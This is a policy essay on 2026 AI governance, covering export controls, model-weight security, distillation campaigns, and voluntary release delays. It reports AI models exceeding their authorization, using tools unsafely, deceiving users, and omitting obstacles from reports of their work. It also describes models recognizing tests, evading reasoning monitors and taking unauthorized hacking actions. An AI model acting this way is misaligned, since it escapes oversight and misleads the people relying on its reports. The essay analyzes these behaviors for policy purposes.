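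The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers send text to its servers and receive text back, but the weights don't move. The Miami Herald reported that export-control experts think the regulations don't control this kind of remote access. Commerce can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that this rule fits the case poorly. Users do receive the model's answers, but the letter put the license requirement on the models and not on any particular answers, and Commerce's own export bureau has said that potential access isn't a release. The essay also considers another route, in which Commerce would have added the models to its list of controlled items. Anthropic complied and Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, which left these questions open. OpenAI's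 restriction has no published legal basis, though a truly voluntary agreement wouldn't need one.

The public did not get an adequate explanation of either episode. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic or the justification for it, and OpenAI's agreement remains private. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. A review might have helped, because CAISI, which is in the same department, had people who could have checked whether the Amazon result was unusual.

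Equal treatment is harder to judge. Commerce recalled Anthropic's model over a result that GPT-5.5 could reproduce, while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. That difference might be justified because Fable 5 is built on a stronger model, so a worse jailbreak would have released more dangerous abilities. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Nothing the government has published confirms or dispels the suspicion that the dispute influenced the June order. Similarly, a company left off the list of trusted partners can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections in Washington.

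Unequal or unpredictable enforcement also weakens the incentive to be careful. In the simple race between two developers, a certain penalty above 2 for going fast was enough to make both choose security. Suppose instead that a penalty of size *p* hits a fast developer with probability *a* and a secure one with probability *b*. Being secure now pays only if

(*a* − *b*) × *p* > 2.

If the penalty is 10, and a fast developer has a 50 percent chance of incurring it while a secure one has a 10 percent chance, the difference in expected penalty is 4, which is enough to deter developers from going fast. If the secure developer's chance rises to 40 percent, the difference falls to 1, and both developers go fast again even though the penalty is just as heavy. Anthropic had given Fable 5 its strongest safeguards yet, and doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. If other developers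 concluded that this effort had made little difference to the risk of a recall, the order would have weakened their reason to copy it.

Neither company had a good way to appeal. Commerce's order required a license, which Anthropic could in theory have sought for its foreign users. In practice, it negotiated with Commerce while its customers waited. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, and members of Congress have since proposed versions of such a law. OpenAI could presumably have withdrawn from its agreement, at its own risk. Customers whom officials did not approve had no published procedure for asking why.

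The government's response was strongest on speed. The power to cut off access within ninety minutes will be valuable if a jailbreak ever gives thousands of people the full abilities of a model like Mythos 5. Restoring access took much longer. Partial approval came after 14 days and the controls ended after 18, although Anthropic had argued on the first evening that other models could do the same things. Both restrictions were still shorter than the 30 days the executive order allows for a review before release, when no customer has yet built anything on the model.

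## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it still controlled the model's weights. Staged releases, identity checks and government reviews all depend on that control, and a thief who copied the weights would bypass all of them. The thief could also strip out the safeguards and pass the altered model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. Defenders would lose any head start, possibly without knowing it.

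The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND (2024) that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

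### Why developers spend too little on security

RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. Developers have a commercial interest in preventing theft, but an undated essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that they still spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and because a company that invests heavily in security can fall behind rivals that don't.

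Suppose a security project costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The project would save society $1 billion on average, but only $100 million of that would go to the developer, so the developer wouldn't find it worth buying. If the developer had to pay for half of other people's losses, its expected saving would rise to $550 million and it would buy the project.

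Competition adds to the problem because customers can tell within hours that a new model writes better code, but may never learn how well its developer guards the weights. A developer that delays security work to gain three months on its rivals could lose its whole lead in one theft, and would then feel more pressure to race.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* is still the usual reference for how much protection is enough. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from deceptive emails to an armed break-in. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

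| Level | Attacker | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access records, basic staff training |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, monitoring for insider threats |
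| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights even while a processor uses them |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's resources | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, safeguards equal to those for top secret material |

RAND gives budgets for the attackers but no price or timetable for reaching each level, though the effort clearly rises steeply. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that companies can buy or adopt quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from weights to research ideas. It says an ordinary company can probably reach the third level, but that the fourth and fifth would change how the company works and might require government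 help. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". SL4 may require changes to how data centers are set up, and some SL5 measures could take years, so a developer that starts on these levels only after a model proves dangerous will have to protect it with whatever security it already has.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, one attempt succeeds 25 percent of the time against two layers, 6 percent against four and 0.4 percent against eight. But states can try repeatedly, and over ten attempts the chance of at least one success is 94 percent with two layers, 48 percent with four and 4 percent with eight. These figures hold only if the layers and the attempts are independent. An administrator who can switch off all eight layers reduces them to one, which is why so much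 of the effort at the higher levels goes into staff.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data makes weights slower to steal because the files are so large. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, take about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If hardware lets only 4 megabytes out of the building each second, roughly enough for a million tokens of text, the copy takes four and a half days. That gives the security team time to notice, but a busier service would need a higher limit. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

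The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgment, and nobody has tested them in full.

### What developers promise

Some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the time of IFP's essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

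*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' written policies. In one policy it quotes, the developer promises measures from RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at dangerous tasks. The policy scored zero for measurable security thresholds. Waiting for that evidence is a bigger weakness, because protection against states takes a long time to build.

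Anthropic's promises are easier to track because the company logs its changes to them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 measures it put into effect with Claude Opus 4 that same month, including stronger security for model weights.

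But Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the revision minor. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so Anthropic's third level required less protection against insiders than RAND's.

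A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its reasons were that government action had been slow, that tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards. It cited RAND's judgment on SL5 as an example of the last problem.

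The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. It also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to pursue several security projects. It won't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, but has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same. A developer would behave this way in the version of the two-developer race where each prefers to be secure if its rival is.

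In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that Anthropic should try hard to meet the standards it wants for everyone. Anthropic defends the policy by arguing that a promise no company can keep doesn't protect anyone. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, which RAND considered difficult and disruptive but did not call impossible.

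Anthropic's firm promises became weaker, but the work it describes became more ambitious. In May 2026 it postponed a study of how its research would function under extreme security, moving the date from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could first work on a long list of ordinary improvements. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records the company's doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and begun using some of the necessary controls, and it planned to run models in isolation soon, though it had left most of the matching physical security for later. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from the expected weights, which could reveal that an intruder had altered the model.

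Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry at that point. But its target date for completing "a strong majority" of its listed security improvements is July 1, 2027, which could be months too late.

Outsiders can compare these documents but can check very little of what the companies have built. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has a section on weight security. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside review of such reports and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but reviewing a report is a weaker test than hiring a team to try to steal the weights. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies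 sometimes still stored weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this would fail SL2.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, copies abilities without access to the weights. A rival that does this still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the copy is usually less capable than the original. But the rival doesn't have to break in, because every customer receives answers. Even storing the weights at SL5 wouldn't prevent distillation of a model on public sale. A model that only the developer's own staff can use is safe from most distillation, though its weights can still be stolen.

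Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is over rivals distilling them without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a congressional committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI said Chinese companies used intermediaries and unauthorized resellers to get around its access restrictions, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports.

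Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a developer that looks at one account at a time could easily miss such a campaign.

The accusations grew in September. American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on September 8, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic separately accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report, names Alibaba, Moonshot,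 DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi among them. It puts one campaign attributed to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times February's total for three companies.

China publicly rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This response doesn't settle what each company did. Other critics point out that many people have accused American developers of training on books and articles without permission. The South China Morning Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

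The size of the campaigns is good evidence that someone tried to copy Claude on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which the disclosures don't measure, as EconoTimes notes. Anthropic can see the accounts and payments, so it is well placed to detect fraud, but outsiders can't easily check which company was behind an account. Anthropic has also long supported export restrictions against China, and these accusations strengthen the case for them.

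Developers can verify customers, limit each account's queries, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and share warnings with each other. Western laboratories have pledged to cooperate on this. These measures make copying harder, but copiers can also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model. Stopping that trade would require controlling what customers do with the model's answers.

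### What stronger protection costs

Protecting model weights slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels do. At SL5, a company could not make even an urgent repair if it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network. Nobody has published a good estimate of the lost time, although Anthropic built its prototypes partly to measure it.

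Protecting the weights is easier than protecting the ideas behind them. Researchers can run experiments through a restricted interface that never lets them copy the weights, but they can't do research without knowing the methods. Those methods are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs only about a third as much computing power as its rival. A short conversation may be enough to reveal such a method, so the highest levels of protection include dividing staff into separate groups and restricting their travel and communication. A company could sensibly choose SL4 for its weights and a much lower level for its ideas, which would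 preserve more of the open discussion that research depends on.

Outside researchers could lose access too. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorized access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and a team of ten embedded evaluators would take up a large share of those places. Restricted interfaces would let evaluators test a model without being able to copy it. But these interfaces are less useful to researchers who study the weights themselves, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny could use security as an excuse to exclude them.

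Companies have some reason to keep their defenses secret, because a detailed description would help an attacker. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its roadmap, and shares the full version with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. But redactions can also hide weak defenses. An independent tester could publish the security level a developer had passed and the date of the test without revealing how the defenses work. Customers and rivals could then compare developers' security, which they mostly can't do now.

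### Whether governments should help

SL5 is meant to withstand a billion-dollar operation backed by a state's intelligence services. It is hard to see why a company should face that alone, especially if much of the damage would fall on the public. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* made an early version of this argument, proposing that advanced AI be treated much like critical infrastructure. RAND also expects SL5 to need help from the national security community.

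IFP's essay, by people who worked on RAND's security levels, proposes a two-to-three-year American program. Intelligence agencies would warn developers about threats and stage realistic attacks on them every quarter. Public money would pay for research into more secure chips and software. The government would first build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then full-scale SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own the large sites and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. The authors want the tools ready before anyone decides whether to require them, so that the preparation doesn't have to slow AI development.

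The objection is that protection of this kind would bring developers under state control. A government that owns the building decides who may enter it, and one that vets staff can exclude people for reasons other than security. Commerce's June order already covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce had to cite a law for that order, even if the law's application was doubtful. If it were the landlord, it could cut a developer off from its own model with much less explanation. Agencies that test a company's defenses also learn how to get past them, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic organizations.

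The strength of this objection depends on the kind of help. Threat warnings and research on secure hardware give a government little power over a developer, particularly if smaller companies can use the results too. Staged attacks give it more, since the testers learn where the defenses are weak. Government ownership of the data centers gives it the most, and the case for that depends on whether companies could reach SL5 in their own buildings. The pilot sites would help answer that question before anyone spent tens of billions. A government could also pay for secure buildings that developers own, under a law that bars officials from using or copying the weights without a court's permission.

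## GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that companies held back

A developer that guards a model's weights well still has to decide whether the model is fit to use. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own safety standards. Two months later, Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks. No law required either decision. If companies and their rivals voluntarily hold back dangerous models, governments have less to enforce.

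### The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to do complex work with little human help, and planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorization and in telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

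The improvement may have helped cause the failures. Developers train models to persist because a model that gives up easily is no use for long tasks, but a persistent model can treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around.

OpenAI held the model back because of its disobedience and misreporting, not its abilities. The company had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. This makes GPT-6.1 Astra a fairly easy case for voluntary restraint. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it endangered nobody else. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that served its customers well but put other people at risk.

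Jain explained the decision, but the news reports don't name who made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The leaders could therefore have been more or less cautious than the group advised, and outsiders can't tell whether anybody disagreed.

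### What was different about GPT-6.2 Astra

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain said OpenAI would investigate the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further with rewards for correct behavior. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Customers had expected a new flagship in October, so they waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned.

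GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

There is less evidence that the new model behaved better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The quoted passages compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1. On most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognizing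 when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behavior and planned to give the version of the model that refuses fewer hacking requests only to customers approved for its strictest access tier. AISI and the companies SecureBio and Irregular tested the model's dangerous abilities.

These facts suggest that OpenAI may have required the new model to behave roughly as well as the one already on sale, though it hasn't stated such a rule. GPT-6.1 would have failed that requirement and GPT-6.2 would have roughly met it. Risk could still rise under such a rule, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same rate of misbehavior. Mowshowitz adds that models increasingly recognize tests, so a new model may behave worse than the old one even if its score is the same.

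### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the public release of its latest model and limit employees' use of it. The company did this because it thought that, without stronger safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model and the model was more likely to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

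The six-week delay ends around January 11, 2027. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is a real condition, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is satisfied. A stated pass mark for the classifiers would have been more convincing.

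Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors when it chose to wait. Claude Fable 5.2, which it was already selling, led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer with that lead can wait six weeks with little fear of losing customers. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader likewise takes more care when its lead is larger. A delay by a company that had fallen behind would be a harder test of whether companies will hold models back.

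### Why internal use needs its own rules

The day after GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in closed environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, customers get it. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at every stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

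During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves. As employees and then customers give the model wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on controls in surrounding systems. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

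Until recently, most discussion of deployment norms concerned public release. But during 2026, models under test at several developers entered outside companies' systems, which showed that a model can harm strangers before release. Testing before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring, and restored limited access.

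Employees also give a model access that few customers would. At OpenAI this can include the company's code, internal messages and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model that helps with research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6.2 system card that such contributions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but still weaken the safety measures on later models.

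Companies also have a competitive reason to hold models back. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one loses sales but little research speed. Its rivals and the public may not know how far ahead it is, and the American government's review applies only to models about to be released. A norm that covers only public release could therefore encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. That would prevent some misuse but concentrate power in a few companies that outsiders would struggle to hold to account.

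Some rules for internal use already exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a critical level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. This wait is short, but unlike a delayed product launch, it limits the speed of research itself.

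### What employees said

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By one count, 1,171 employees eventually signed it. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't call for a pause. They argued that the effort had to be international because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

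The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people from Google DeepMind and Meta, so some of the people asking for help with slowing down were among those setting the pace. They disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

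OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Amodei went further than the letter in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also outlines possible legislation, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to CyberScoop, he favored holding back the training of new models until developers had built matching safeguards, because that gives them a reason to make the technology safer.

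### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times between July and November, and not only at the point of release.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Until it had new tests and monitoring |
| From July | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
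| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| From September 20 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Release and full internal use of its latest model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer, probably in response to similar trouble rather than to copy each other. In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a public split. On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*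 (2026) dates those pauses to the weeks after Anthropic's own incidents, which it had disclosed in July. Anthropic also missed a chance to reassure its rivals by not disclosing its pauses sooner.

Rivals did not wait for OpenAI in the fall. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had outscored GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had outscored it on the Artificial Analysis index, 60 to 57. A company whose own model passes its tests has no particular reason to wait for a rival whose model failed, so these releases don't prove carelessness. OpenAI also kept releasing other models, and its *Deployment safety* page lists the safety documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and for October updates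 to two smaller models. In early December, it was still too soon to tell how rivals would respond to Anthropic's November delay.

Letting outside evaluators work inside the company was the practice that spread most clearly. Anthropic committed to it in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same, as Alberto reported. A company gives up much less by doing this than by withholding a product, which may be why the practice spread so quickly.

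To explain how good practices spread, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and the July letter shows that many researchers care about pace. However, Amodei is describing his own company's success, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might name a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that this influence works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

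Both companies' policies allow them to relax their precautions if other developers don't take similar ones. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy change also softened its practice of pausing work on dangerous models, and that the company would now stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. These clauses are understandable, since holding back a model achieves less once people can get the same ability elsewhere, but they also mean that one careless developer could lead others to loosen their standards.

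### The cost of waiting

Neither company has given a figure for the sales it lost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

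Before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's flagship trailed the best models from both Anthropic and Google on the Artificial Analysis index, and afterward it ranked second. Nobody outside the company knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored, so canceling it may explain only part of the earlier gap. But the recovery suggests that the cancellation did little lasting damage to OpenAI's technical position.

Competition can leave a company with much less reason to delay a release, even if the model is just as dangerous. Suppose a new model would add $100 million a week in revenue. A six-week delay would cost $600 million, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by more than six percentage points. If rivals would use those six weeks to win away customers worth another $2 billion, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 26 points.

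### Whether outsiders could check the reasons

Shelved models are hard to examine because developers usually publish test results at release. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has little beyond Jain's account and the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Independent testing by AISI provides some indirect support. It found a related problem in the model's immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

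Anthropic's delay should be easier to check because staff from SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now work inside the company with what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have not fully kept their promise of such access, partly to protect trade secrets. If the evaluators can see the classifier results and publish their opinion in January, Anthropic's condition for release could become much more meaningful. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most safety testing still happens within the companies.

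### Norm, scandal or marketing

Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for the summer's pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let’s do it proactively." Most of the pauses were indeed reactive. They followed incidents that the companies had suffered, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while Florida's attorney general was asking a court to restrict its new models. The pause that OpenAI described on July 20 was an exception, because the company had acted on what its own staff saw before the summer's scandal broke.

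The suspicion that these companies are marketing their models comes mostly from their plans to sell shares. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed for an offering that would value it at close to $1 trillion, and Fudan University (2026) describes observers who connected the two. Calling a model too powerful to release also advertises its power. The suspicion fits Anthropic's November announcement better than OpenAI's in September. OpenAI disclosed just before its annual developer conference that its next product exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, which few companies would choose to tell customers.

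Most of these decisions are best explained as responses to scandal, but the procedures that came out of it could outlast it. OpenAI now requires a review before staff use a model, and both companies have promised outsiders a place inside the company. A norm would also need consequences for developers that don't hold back, and there are none yet. A rival could release a worse-behaved model tomorrow without breaking any agreement with either company. If Anthropic extended its delay in January after a competitor had overtaken it, that would be better evidence of a norm.

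## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on state use of AI

A developer can sell a model and still prohibit some uses of it. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military but prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets on their own. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Both unlimited government use of AI and a company's power to set limits for a government can threaten democratic strength.

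### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always excluded the two prohibited uses.

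The limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", with no other restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

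Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models and more testing could eventually answer the objection about weapons, but the objection about surveillance gets stronger as models improve.

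Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

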